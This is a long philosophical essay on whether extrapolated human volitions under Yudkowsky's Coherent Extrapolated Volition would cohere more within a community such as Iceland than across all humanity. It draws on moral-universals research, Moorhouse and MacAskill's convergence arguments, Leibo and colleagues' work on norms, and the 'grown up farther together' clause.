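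The score of 961 out of 962 is less decisive than it sounds, because the coding rules counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and words such as "brave" and "fair" are already compliments. The seven behaviours also don't cover all of morality. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the 2019 study, points out that no culture is indifferent to sexual behaviour, which he thinks cooperation cannot explain.

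A bigger limitation for this question is that Curry and colleagues recorded only whether people valued a behaviour. They could not measure how strongly people valued it, or what they did when values conflicted. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others did the reverse. Some put a duty of revenge above everything else, while others cared more about keeping the group together. Almost every society respected property, but they differed on who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people.

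These differences would matter to an AI that had to act on what people want. Suppose an official has one job to give and must choose between a nephew who needs it and a better-qualified stranger. People everywhere may value both family loyalty and fairness, but humanity might still disagree about whom to hire because people rank the two values differently. A community whose members mostly rank them the same way would agree.

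Members of a community don't always share a ranking either. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on the study, recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought a son should do what is right even when his father wants otherwise. Two further commenters, Smith and Kurzban, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The one who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, and the other preferred equal shares. Extrapolation might do more to resolve the second disagreement than the first, since people would probably not want self-interest to decide what they consider fair.

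Group loyalty raises a different problem. Under the coding rules, helping one's group includes taking its side in disputes, giving its members preferential treatment and going to war to defend it. Two soldiers in opposing trenches can both value loyalty and therefore want opposite outcomes, though the same value would unite each with his own countrymen. So this moral universal makes volitions cohere better within a community than across humanity, unless people on reflection would care less about which group is theirs.

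### Whether a people has to come first

Mill thought that people needed a common sense of nationality before they could govern themselves together. If he was right, humanity lacks something that many communities already have. The political theorists Christian List and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi reply in *Can There Be a Global Demos?* (2010) that earlier writers paid too much attention to who belongs to a demos, a people that can rule itself democratically, and too little to what it must be able to do. On their view, to be a demos, a group must be able to act as an agent when it organises itself democratically, which means forming reasonably consistent aims and carrying them out.

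Mill's own example of Switzerland, with its several languages, suggests that a group can build that capacity without first having a common identity. If fellow-feeling can come from acting together, its absence today does not show that humanity could never have it.

The reply works better for government than for CEV. A court of nine judges can decide a case by five votes to four and enforce its decision consistently, but the judges still disagree. Similarly, humanity could become able to act as one agent while its members' volitions remained opposed. CEV needs agreement, and institutions that manage disagreement well may make agreement less necessary for government without producing any.

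People might, however, agree on the institutions themselves. Yudkowsky hopes that humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a small set of background rules and not arrange every detail of people's lives. Finns and Tamils who would never agree on how to bring up children might both accept a rule that each family decides for itself. Extrapolating from the whole species would then produce something useful to act on, even where communities still disagree widely. But the disagreements about ranking would return in hard cases, such as what to do about a family or community that mistreats its own members.

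### Whether a dictator shares the core

If people everywhere share a core of decent wishes, even very bad people should have some of it. In the spring of 2026, LessWrong users applied this idea to Vladimir Putin. Habryka argues in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that much of what dictators do, such as paying off allies, crushing rivals and faking elections, is necessary for staying in power, and that Putin could stop if he had nothing to fear. He thinks that rising to the top of a regime depends far more on competence than on evil, and guesses that Putin is worse than about 90% of people. Putin also has friends, presumably loves some people, and finds many of the same things beautiful as everyone else.

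Habryka takes seriously the possibility that a dictator would torture his enemies for ever. But a dictator could torture an enemy he hated on one planet, and would need a much stranger motive to create and torture trillions of copies of him. Habryka is more than 90% confident that Putin, at least, would not fill the universe with people to terrorise.

Several readers of the post disagree. One, who thinks Putin controlling such an AI would be worse than human extinction, argues that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that cruelty might survive reflection. A religious zealot might lose his faith and still feel that a just world should contain a hell. The same reader worries that a selfish ruler would use most of the universe to prolong his own life and keep only a small court to bully. Habryka answers that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have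 children, which would eventually fill the universe with people.

No one in the discussion has much evidence. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one reader guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, rising to perhaps 10% among those who gain great power. The same reader looked at hereditary rulers who had lived without much pressure and judged that about half had ruled fairly well, while the rest had mostly served the nobles around them. If the 1% guess is roughly right, committed sadists would have little effect on a volition extrapolated from all of humanity, and about as little on one extrapolated from a typical community, where they would also be about 1% of the members.

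A larger selfish group would be a more serious problem. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would be kind when extrapolated. The other 80% might then agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the 80%. Humanity would have cohered, though the kind minority would be horrified. He regards this as a real possibility but refuses to prohibit it in advance, because that would replace humanity's judgment with the programmers'.

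Habryka's standard is also low for a test of agreement. He compares Putin's ideal world with an empty universe, or with one shaped by an animal or an AI with nobody to defer to, so many incompatible worlds could meet the standard. He allows that the flourishing beings in them might be copies of the person whose volition the AI extrapolated, that person's children, or strange new minds.

He also expects patriots to want their own country to prosper and its values to spread. People in most countries could have that wish, but it would unite only people from the same country. With whole galaxies to share, a Russian and a Ukrainian could both see their countries prosper, but their countries still couldn't both have Crimea. Abundance would probably do more to reconcile people's wishes across humanity than within a typical community, because humanity contains the rivalries between communities as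 well as those inside them. It would help least where people want their own values to prevail everywhere, because opposing sides couldn't both get that however many galaxies there were.

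## The case that neither coheres

Abundance could also expose disagreements that scarcity now hides. People who lack clean water and medicine can want the same things without finding out whether they agree on anything else. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that much of today's agreement is of this kind in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They think people with ample time, wealth and AI advice would be unlikely to come to share one view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Their arguments are about humanity, but most also apply to a village.

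### Agreement about means

Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Some people think a good life is a pleasant one, and others think it is one in which you get what you want, but both groups approve of curing malaria. They might disagree if they had much more control over how lives go. A life designed purely for pleasure might become uniform bliss in which a person hardly has any preferences, and those who value getting what you want could regard it as nearly worthless.

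Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people with different values listing improvements to the world in order of priority. The lists all start with ending easily curable diseases and extreme poverty. Eventually they diverge, and one side's best future may then rule out the other's.

The seven values that Curry and colleagues found across 60 societies may be partly of this kind, since on their theory these values help solve problems of cooperation. If machines ended scarcity and kept the peace, some people would probably still admire bravery for its own sake, and others might not.

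Neighbours also agree about means. Everyone in a village may want a new road, but one person wants it to get to hospital, another to bring in tourists and a third to leave. Once nobody needed the road, they would agree on little else.

People also conform to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, which had been a defining practice of the Church. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this case to argue that agreement can come from pressure rather than reflection. If Velleman is right, communities put a lot of this pressure on their members, so an AI might find less agreement among people who no longer had to worry about their neighbours' opinions.

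But Mormons who disapprove of polygamy today do so sincerely, and learning why their Church changed its teaching would probably not make many of them want to change it back. Pressure can produce sincere values, and extrapolation might preserve them.

### Long walks from nearby starting points

Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral reflection may work like this, and that people have so far done very little of it. In the future, some people might stay human while others copy their minds into computers and edit the copies. People might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

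A footnote to *Convergence and compromise* gives a simple model of this picture, in which each person's reflection is a path of many small random steps on a flat surface (Brownian motion). Everyone starts at the same point and moves independently. The expected distance between two people grows in proportion to the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection makes it ten times as large.

There are no communities in this model, but we can add them by giving people different starting points. If two people start a distance $d$ apart, the typical distance between them after reflection is

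$$D = \sqrt{d^2 + r^2}$$

where $r$ is how far apart they would typically be if they had started at the same point. Suppose, for illustration, that two neighbours start 1 unit apart and two strangers start 10 units apart.

| Distance created by reflection alone ($r$) | Two neighbours | Two strangers | Strangers' distance divided by neighbours' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 14.14 | 1.41 |
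| 50 | 50.01 | 50.99 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.50 | 1.005 |

The neighbours start ten times closer together than the strangers, but after enough reflection both pairs are about 100 units apart.

This result depends heavily on assuming that people move independently. If MacIntyre is right that followers of a tradition share standards of reasoning, some of their steps would take them in the same direction. Suppose half of the variance in each person's steps came from influences common to the whole community. After long reflection, neighbours would remain about 71% as far apart as strangers. Both distances would keep growing, though, so a community could always cohere better than humanity without cohering well.

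Unlike a random walk, reflection may also have a destination. If some arguments persuade nearly everyone who understands them, reflection would pull people towards the same views wherever they started. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that reflection is at least partly random. How random it is remains an empirical question, and simulations of reflection offer some evidence.

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a wider range of outcomes that might follow if people had to reformulate their moral values in new concepts. At one extreme, which Ngo has defended, very similar values might end up far apart because the outcome is sensitive to small differences at the start. At the other, very different values might end up close together because they turn out to refer to aspects of the same thing. A shared starting point would help little at either extreme,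 since members of a community would end up as close to outsiders as to one another. The community's advantage would be greatest somewhere in between.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the middle the less likely place to end up. They describe three scenarios:

- Beings with different preferences hardly converge at all.
- Humans converge with one another, but generally not with aliens or AIs.
- A fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs all converge.

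They note that "humans" in the second scenario could be replaced with "co-nationals" or "followers of the same religion", so the case for coherence within a community is a version of that scenario. They doubt that shared preferences are specific enough to bring a group's members to the same conclusions. Something about the world would have to bring them together, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view, and those arguments should persuade outsiders too. The middle scenario is also the more complicated hypothesis, because it needs an influence strong enough to unite all Finns that has little effect on Tamils.

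The claim about communities is only that Finns, for example, would end up with values closer to one another's than to everyone else's. The problem would be serious if the claim were that all Finns would end up with exactly the same values. Partial clustering is common wherever people learn from those around them, as with accents. Random steps might make the clusters less distinct, but it would be surprising if extrapolated values had no connection with the culture people came from.

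### Choices that reflection leaves open

Suppose two people became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open choices "free parameters". They see no reason why different people would make all the same choices if there are no objective moral facts. There are astronomically many options, so shared human preferences would be very unlikely to lead two people to the same one.

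Non-utilitarians must also decide whether anything besides welfare matters, how to weigh it against welfare, and how quickly additional amounts of a good decline in value.

The method of reflection leaves choices open too. When two of your beliefs conflict, you have to decide which to give up, or whether to live with the contradiction. You also have to decide how much an intuition counts against a simple theory, and how far you are willing to move from your present views. Yudkowsky's formula settles some of this by specifying more knowledge and faster thinking, but it also asks the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish, which leaves part of the choice to them.

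A community could settle some of these parameters for its members. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may accept only limited reflection, such as reflection that cannot overturn their religion. If all the members of a congregation limited their reflection this way, their volitions would stay close together. But their shared beliefs would still leave many questions open. Lutherans, for example, have no settled doctrine on how large a conscious computer should be, and two Lutherans might disagree about it as much as a Lutheran and a Hindu would.

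Objective moral facts would make agreement more likely, but the correct morality might seem alien, and people could believe it without wanting to act on it. Many people already think they should give more to charity but don't do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner mattered more than anyone else. Most people would presumably buy the present anyway. Shared moral beliefs would therefore produce coherence only if people also came to want to act on them.

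Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain. The background rules Yudkowsky hopes for would need much less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience can still both want to prevent a plague, and so can nearly everyone else. The free parameters are therefore a much bigger problem for detailed plans than for basic protections.

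### Bargains in place of agreement

People with different values may not need to agree if they can make a deal. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people want a utopia that fits common sense, while a smaller group wants to maximize total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can sometimes share the same resources too. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create a society whose members have both.

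Similar people may find it harder to make such deals. Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other, because no single act of worship could satisfy them both. Two members of a community seem more likely to be in Annie and Bob's position than two people from opposite sides of the world, so replacing agreement with bargaining might reduce or even reverse the community's advantage.

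People who want different things can still strike a bargain. If everyone prefers it to no bargain, they share a wish to see it carried out, and an AI following Yudkowsky's rule could act on that wish. Which bargains they would accept depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Under CEV the AI would presumably leave the matter alone, which is fairly mild. Other arrangements could reward threats. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, might threaten to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, using 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats would outweigh the good done with the other 99%.

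Some people think they would want other people's wishes fulfilled even without a bargain, especially the wishes of people who are like them now. This goodwill would benefit a community. In another footnote to *Convergence and compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend for ever, because both the person and the others may change enormously as they reflect. The comparison works well for loyalty based on similarity, but less well for the loyalty people feel towards a brother or sister who has become nothing like them. Some people feel that kind of loyalty to their home town or their church.

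### Societies without a common goal

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the idea that a society's members share some deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand it. They regard CEV as perhaps the most perfect expression of that idea. They argue that societies contain disagreements that no argument will remove, and survive because they have ways to manage conflict, such as courts, legislatures and customs. Rival parties in a parliament, for example, can pass laws together by following its rules, without coming to want the same things.

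*Societal and technological progress as sewing* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities that keep their own values, and the stitches are conventions and institutions. Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational, unbiased people with enough time and information would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values. They consider it optional, like Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They also think it is probably false, because some disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. Like MacIntyre, they think that standards of good argument vary, so that one community trusts an experiment and another trusts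 a sacred text or the word of an elder.

This criticism only partly applies to CEV, because Yudkowsky hopes for convergence but his AI would act only where wishes agreed. Leibo and colleagues' more troubling point is that people can't easily tell which of their moral rules other cultures share, because breaking a purely local rule feels just as wrong as breaking a shared one and brings the same punishment. Designers could therefore mistake their own culture's habits for humanity's wishes and overestimate how well humanity coheres.

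People can share a norm without sharing a volition, so the theory of Leibo and colleagues doesn't show that volitions cohere within a community. They want communities to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, and they describe each patch of the quilt as having its own norms. But they also point out that people obey rules because they accept the authority behind them, fear the police, profit from the system or are used to it, and that many act as if they agree when they don't. A trade union may keep everyone out on strike even though some members would rather be at work. An AI that extrapolated what each member wanted would find that disagreement.

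Extrapolation might also find agreement that the norms conceal. Leibo and colleagues note that norms against discussing politics can stop people from learning how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. If they knew, their apparent support would disappear, and they might turn out to agree quite strongly that the regime should go. In either case, the norms people follow now are poor evidence of what they would want after extrapolation.

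People who give up a convention on reflection might still agree on what they had wanted from it. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. The country switched to the right in 1967 anyway, and hardly anyone there now wants to switch back. Throughout, nearly all Swedes wanted everyone to drive on the same side.

Leibo and colleagues accept that better information could resolve certain disagreements, and that many people support fair procedures and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these principles as products of history that people defend for practical reasons, not as timeless truths. But CEV does not need them to be timeless. If people everywhere would still want armies to spare civilians after extrapolation, their volitions would cohere on that point, wherever that wish came from.

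### What it takes for a group to want something

Some critics of CEV argue that humanity has no existing volition for an AI to find, a more basic problem than how much people would agree. An individual wants things whether or not anyone has a theory about it, but billions of people want something as a group only once someone has specified a rule for settling their disagreements, including those about the rule itself. On this view, the AI's builders would partly create humanity's volition by choosing how to combine people's wishes.

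Suppose a village of 100 people is deciding whether to drain a marsh. Sixty are mildly in favour, ten are strongly opposed, and thirty don't care. Under majority rule, the village wants to drain it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the ten might cancel out the sixty, leaving the village with no coherent wish for the AI to act on. An AI could know every fact about the villagers' minds and still not know which result was the village's will, because those facts don't determine which rule to use.

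The argument applies to a village as much as to humanity, since 100 people are no more a single person than eight billion are. Members of a community do often accept an authority, such as a constitution or a council of elders, so they may at least agree on how to settle their disagreements. But they accept that authority for decisions they can usually reverse, and a discontented member can wait for the next election or move away. They might not accept it for permanent decisions by an extremely powerful AI.

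The more people agree, the less the choice of rule matters. If 99 of the villagers wanted to drain the marsh and the last one didn't mind, almost any sensible rule would give the same result. The argument therefore can't show that volitions would fail to cohere, only that where they did fail, the outcome would depend heavily on a rule someone else had chosen.

Individuals, like groups, have to settle conflicts between their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to quit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill include how to settle such conflicts among their free parameters. But only the smoker has to accept the answer, whereas the villagers need one that the ten who love the marsh can accept too.

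## What "grown up farther together" asks for

People who spend years arguing about a marsh may change what they want, as well as find a rule they can all accept. Yudkowsky's formula allows for this by having the AI work out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". The phrase suggests siblings or schoolfriends, who grew up in a community that already existed. If that is what it means, a small nation would fit the formula better than humanity does, whatever the evidence shows about agreement.

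### The wording

Yudkowsky explains the clause by giving two reasons not to extrapolate each person alone in a padded cell. A forecast of a person that left out their friends would be less accurate. People also make one another nicer, and he wants the extrapolation to include the "memetic and social forces" that do this, meaning the ideas that spread between people and the ways people influence each other's conduct.

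He doesn't want to include every such force. For example, the AI might skip the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He adds in a later passage that social forces count only if we want them to. He also concedes that nobody could predict social interaction in detail, though he thinks a single person's volition is no easier to predict.

"Farther" implies that the growing up has already begun, so the AI would start from today's adults, not from a second childhood, and estimate how they would continue to change. The explanation doesn't mention a common language, history or set of institutions.

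Two other passages indicate who is supposed to grow up with whom. Yudkowsky says that on moral questions he would trust the answer he would give if he "had grown up farther with you all". Taken alone, "you all" might mean only his readers. But in his thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers, the programmers advise him to extrapolate an Eliezer who had grown up farther "together with humanity", because such a person might escape his fundamental errors. This advice would make little sense if he grew up only among people like himself, since they may share his errors.

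### Three ways to read it

The phrase could mean that the people already form a community, whose future the AI imagines. This fits the ordinary use of "grow up together", and "farther" somewhat supports it, since people can't go farther together unless they have already come some way. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the 2004 base was six billion people, many of whom shared no language. We could keep the reading by calling humanity a community because its members trade, travel and affect one another, but that sense of "community" is too weak to distinguish Icelanders from everyone else.

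The paper does assume that people share an emotional psychology. Yudkowsky describes it as an invisible background assumption in human interactions, which is why he expects moral rules that work on a human student to fail on an AI. But Finns and Tamils share that psychology, so they could grow up together in his sense without first having a common culture.

A second reading is that people would become a community during the extrapolation. After fifty imagined years of contact, they might share a language, institutions and a history of dealing with one another. This reading fits well with the phrase "together with humanity" and with the hope that people would make each other nicer. But Yudkowsky never describes such a community or makes the result depend on one. People in regular contact could also form several communities, or keep the ones they have.

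Even if one community formed, its members might not agree. The formula separately requires the AI to act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Those requirements would be mostly unnecessary if growing up together guaranteed agreement. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that his own extrapolated volition might disagree with humanity's on some point.

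The third and most modest reading is that the AI should include realistic social influence. The padded cell supports this directly, as does a later answer in which Yudkowsky says he is picturing a detailed attempt to extrapolate "individual minds and their social interaction". But realism can't be his only criterion, because he is willing to leave out bad television, which is a realistic influence. He wants the influences people would approve of, which may differ from the ones they would actually meet.

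The modest reading, with that correction, fits the text best. The clause requires contact between people but not an existing shared community, though one may result from the contact.

The paper doesn't resolve whom a person should grow up with in the extrapolation. A realistic forecast of an Icelander's next fifty years would have her spend most of them with other Icelanders, whereas growing up "together with humanity" suggests much wider company. The realistic forecast is closer to her actual life, but wider company would give her a better chance of noticing mistakes that her fellow Icelanders all make.

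### The clause in the later statement

Arbital lists three "core directions" for extrapolating an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. The list doesn't include growing up together.

The clause's absence from the list is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky had dropped the idea. The list covers extrapolation "considered on an individual level", where one wouldn't expect a clause about groups, and the word "core" leaves room for other directions. The opening summary on the same page is slightly better evidence, because it describes CEV for all existing humans and has the same three improvements without the fourth. The Arbital text on LessWrong's wiki, last updated in August 2023, still has that summary. The page doesn't explain the omission or reject the 2004 clause.

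Other people still appear in the examples. In one from Arbital, you want revenge on the Capulets, but a long talk with somebody about how revenge affects civilisations could change your mind. The other person is there to supply arguments, and a book might do as well. The example doesn't depend on whether the two of you become friends or whether the other person's views change too.

Arbital's passage about moral progress may also explain why the clause disappeared, though this is a guess. Arbital warns against simply predicting what civilisations would think a thousand years from now, because the AI itself would affect the result and because people might by then have damaged their own minds while trying to modify them. Change counts as progress only if it comes from something like new facts, more arguments or better self-understanding. By that standard, fifty years of living together would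 not improve anyone's values just by changing them.

The difference matters for communities. An AI that only supplies facts, arguments and self-knowledge could in principle extrapolate each person separately and compare the results afterwards. It can't do this if people also grow up together, because each person's development then depends on others who are developing at the same time.

### One person, two upbringings

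Sigrún, an invented example, is a thirty-year-old nurse in the Icelandic town of Akureyri. She hasn't decided whether grown children should be expected to look after their elderly parents at home.

Suppose the AI extrapolates her among Icelanders. She spends fifty imagined years with people who mostly rely on public care and think it lets old people stay independent of their children. She comes to agree, and to think that if families were expected to provide care at home, the work would fall mainly on daughters. Now suppose the AI extrapolates her among all of humanity. Many of her closest friends, and the man she marries, come from families where three generations share a house. She nurses her mother-in-law for six years and comes to think that a society which doesn't expect this has lost something important.

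In both cases she knows every relevant fact and has heard every argument. An Icelander can learn how families live in Chennai without leaving Akureyri, and knowledge alone might lead the two Sigrúns to agree. But she may also have learned from loving particular people, being ashamed in front of them and caring for one of them. Those experiences can change how much weight she gives to facts she already knew. Unless something in the rest of the formula cancels their effect, extrapolation produces two different Sigrúns, each probably content with her own view.

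*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, gives a starker contrast. A hunter-gatherer cares about succeeding at hunting and becoming chief. A modern computer scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which the squares of a grid switch on and off, could end up with every square off. That wish could hardly occur to anyone who had grown up without mathematics. Sigrún's case is subtler, because she could understand both views of elderly care from the start, and which one she adopts depends only on the people she spends time with.

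If people grow up with the others in their extrapolation base, each person's extrapolated volition depends on who is in that base. Changing the base therefore changes what each person would want, as well as whose volitions count. All of humanity, extrapolated together, might want something that Icelanders extrapolated among themselves would not. This couldn't happen if each person had one fixed extrapolated volition, because anything all humanity wanted, all Icelanders would want too.

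We can separate the two effects. Write $A(G \mid K)$ for the share of group $G$ on the larger side of some question after its members have grown up in company $K$. With $I$ for Icelanders and $H$ for humankind,

$$A(I \mid I) - A(H \mid H) = \big[A(I \mid I) - A(I \mid H)\big] + \big[A(I \mid H) - A(H \mid H)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the company Icelanders keep. The second compares Icelanders with everyone else when all have kept the same company. Here are invented figures for the question about elderly parents.

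| People whose volitions count | Company in which they grow up | Larger side |
|---|---|---|
| Icelanders | Icelanders | 85% against expecting care at home |
| Icelanders | Humankind | 60% in favour |
| Humankind | Humankind | 70% in favour |

Iceland's apparent lead of 15 percentage points combines a gain of 25 points from company with a loss of 10 from membership. If these Icelanders were brought up alongside everyone else, they would agree with one another less than humanity does (60% compared with 70%). Someone who quoted only the 85% and the 70% would wrongly attribute Iceland's lead to its people's shared past, when it comes from the imagined future in which they grow up together.

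The company doesn't have to match the base. It can't when the base is one person, because that person would then grow up alone, in the padded cell. The advice to extrapolate an Eliezer who had grown up with humanity already separates the two, since it extrapolates one man's volition but gives him everybody's company. In the same passage, Yudkowsky treats including all the world in the extrapolation as further advice.

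An AI could therefore use Iceland as its base and humanity as the company. That would restore the single list and make the comparison between Iceland and humanity a fair test of whether existing ties matter. It would also remove one advantage of a small base, since the AI would have to model eight billion people changing together to find out what roughly 400,000 of them want.

A safeguard proposed on Arbital has the same ambiguity. The AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, and let these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result. If each person has one volition, a contributor, Grace, has the same wishes both times. If the contributors grow up only among themselves, the Grace who votes might be horrified by something the Grace who grew up with humanity wanted.

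### Language, lessons and rules of argument

No one could literally grow up with eight billion people. If Sigrún gave each of them one minute and never slept, she would meet about 26 million in fifty years, or a third of one per cent. So a model of humanity growing up together needs some rule about who meets whom.

The rule for who meets whom could decide most of the outcome. If Sigrún met people at random, only about one in 20,000 would be an Icelander, and more than one in six would be Indian. If she could choose whom to meet, she might choose people who spoke Icelandic, and then the extrapolation "together with humanity" would look much like the one among compatriots. Both arrangements put everyone in a single imagined world, and Yudkowsky doesn't choose between them.

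They also need to understand one another. The AI could give everyone a common language, teach everyone all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, or translate. A common language would favour the people whose ideas it already expresses easily. Translation avoids that, but if Walzer is right about honour, dignity and respect, a translator who always used one word for all three would make some disagreements seem settled by hiding them.

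Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer from the "Islets of Langerhans", where no one has heard of artificial intelligence. Before he could say how to program a friendly AI, Fred would need years of teaching in subjects unknown on the Islets, and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He would come to reject many of the beliefs he grew up with. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of his possible future selves, and expects that different future selves would write different AIs.

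A teacher has to choose the order of the lessons and which questions get the most time. Fred's teacher could begin with evolutionary biology or with the stories of the Islets, and whichever came first might affect how he heard the other. The people in the model also need rules for arguing, such as whether an elder can end a discussion, whether a sacred text counts as evidence, and whether people may shame someone who disagrees. Icelanders already have customs for this, more or less. Humanity has several sets of them, so an AI that models everybody together has to combine them, pick one, or predict which would win.

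The problem is literal for babies, who still have to grow up. A six-month-old has no first language to preserve and no opinion about how to acquire one. Yudkowsky points out that an infant's path to becoming an ordinary human being is set by its genes and parents, not by anything in its mind. An infant extrapolated alone might turn into something very intelligent that was never recognisably a person. To avoid this, the AI's extrapolation has to include somebody raising the child, in some language and with some idea of how children should turn out.

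The builders could choose all these things, and Yudkowsky admits they can't avoid influencing the outcome: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He wants to keep that influence small. If the first attempt at an initial design fails, he would allow the programmers perhaps three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$). By the same measure, builders who tried 1,000 imagined upbringings and kept the one they liked best would have about 10 bits.

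They would also be tempted to keep whichever upbringing produced the most agreement. Yudkowsky would accept a limited search for a version of CEV that coheres, but his search varies only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to do things in, and it has to stop at a satisfactory answer. A search through possible schools and languages would be far larger, and it could succeed by finding a school that teaches everyone to agree.

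Letting extrapolated people choose their own upbringing avoids this but is circular, since they need an upbringing before they can choose. Yudkowsky discusses the same circularity in defining wisdom. We can't define wisdom as whatever we would choose if we were wiser, but we can ask people who know more and think faster how they would define it, then ask the wiser people who result, and continue until the answer stops changing. The AI could do this with upbringings, starting from what Sigrún would ask for today.

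The answers might settle in different places depending on where they started. Yudkowsky sees this possibility for the design of CEV as a whole and isn't much troubled by it, provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. It is a bigger problem for comparing coherence. People might be nearly unanimous at one stopping point and bitterly divided at another, and in that case we couldn't say whether humanity coheres without specifying where the process began.

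### People who would rather grow up apart

Some people might not want to grow up together with others, even in an extrapolation. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which lets people decide which of their own desires count, might let them opt out. Yudkowsky applies the clause to desires and parts of a personality, and the company someone keeps is neither, so this use goes a little beyond what he says. Still, it would be odd to let a man exclude his envy but not object to fifty imagined years with people he detests.

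The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off most of the outsiders who tried to land there. Arbital would include uncontacted tribes like theirs in the base. But if everyone in the base grows up together, including the Sentinelese means forming their volitions through the contact they refuse.

Perhaps the Sentinelese would stop refusing if they knew more. They may fear violence or disease, and simulated visitors would bring neither. But to find out, the AI would have to predict how they would feel about contact once they understood it, and the most direct way to do that is to model the contact. The Sentinelese who approved would then be people whom contact had already changed.

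A reader similarly objects to Yudkowsky that a collective process could coerce individuals. He replies that a collective process can later hand decisions to individuals, but an individual process can't later become collective, so it is more cautious to start together. He also thinks that people affecting one another without consent is a basic part of human life. For upbringing, this would mean that everyone grows up together and may separate afterwards. But someone who would have declined at the beginning could decide to stay after fifty years because growing up together had changed them.

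Suppose the AI respects every refusal instead. Sigrún wants to grow up with her estranged brother, but he doesn't want to grow up with her. The AI could include him in her extrapolation and leave her out of his, but it would then be modelling two versions of him, one reconciled with her and one not. With enough such cases, each person would have a separate imagined world, and there would be no shared history. If refusals mostly followed existing divisions, people would sort themselves into groups, and many would end up in the communities they already have, even though the clause doesn't presuppose communities.

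Because these are only models, the AI doesn't have to settle on one. For uncertain predictions, Yudkowsky suggests "figuring it both ways and computing the spread", and leaving options open where the results differ. An AI could treat upbringing in the same way, although this spread would come from a choice about how to build the model, while most spread comes from unpredictability in the person. It would extrapolate Sigrún among Icelanders, among humankind and in whatever company she would choose, and give full weight only to wishes she had every time. Both Sigrúns want old people to be safe and free from pain but disagree about whose job it is to look after them, so the AI would leave that question open.

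Someone would still have to decide which upbringings to try, since hardly any wish would survive every conceivable upbringing. A wish that Icelanders hold only because they grew up among Icelanders would fail the test, even if every Icelander shared it.

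## How agreement changes with the size of the group

When the extrapolation base shrinks from humanity to Iceland, the AI counts fewer people's wishes, and it may also change whom those people grow up with in the extrapolation. If the AI has settled on one upbringing for everyone, each Icelander wants the same things whichever group the AI counts them in, and only the first change remains. Even then, whether Icelanders agree more than humanity does depends on how the AI measures agreement.

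### Unanimity

The strictest measure counts only the wishes that every member of a group $G$ has. Call this set of wishes $U(G)$, and let $S$ be any smaller group inside $G$.

1. If a wish is in $U(G)$, every member of $G$ has it, so every member of $S$ has it.
2. The wish is therefore in $U(S)$, and so $U(G) \subseteq U(S)$.

A community therefore agrees on everything that humanity agrees on, and perhaps on more. But the proof doesn't depend on history, language or institutions, and it applies equally to an arbitrary group, such as people born on a Tuesday, and to a single person. Removing people from the base never reduces unanimous agreement, so unanimity gives no reason to stop at the size of a community.

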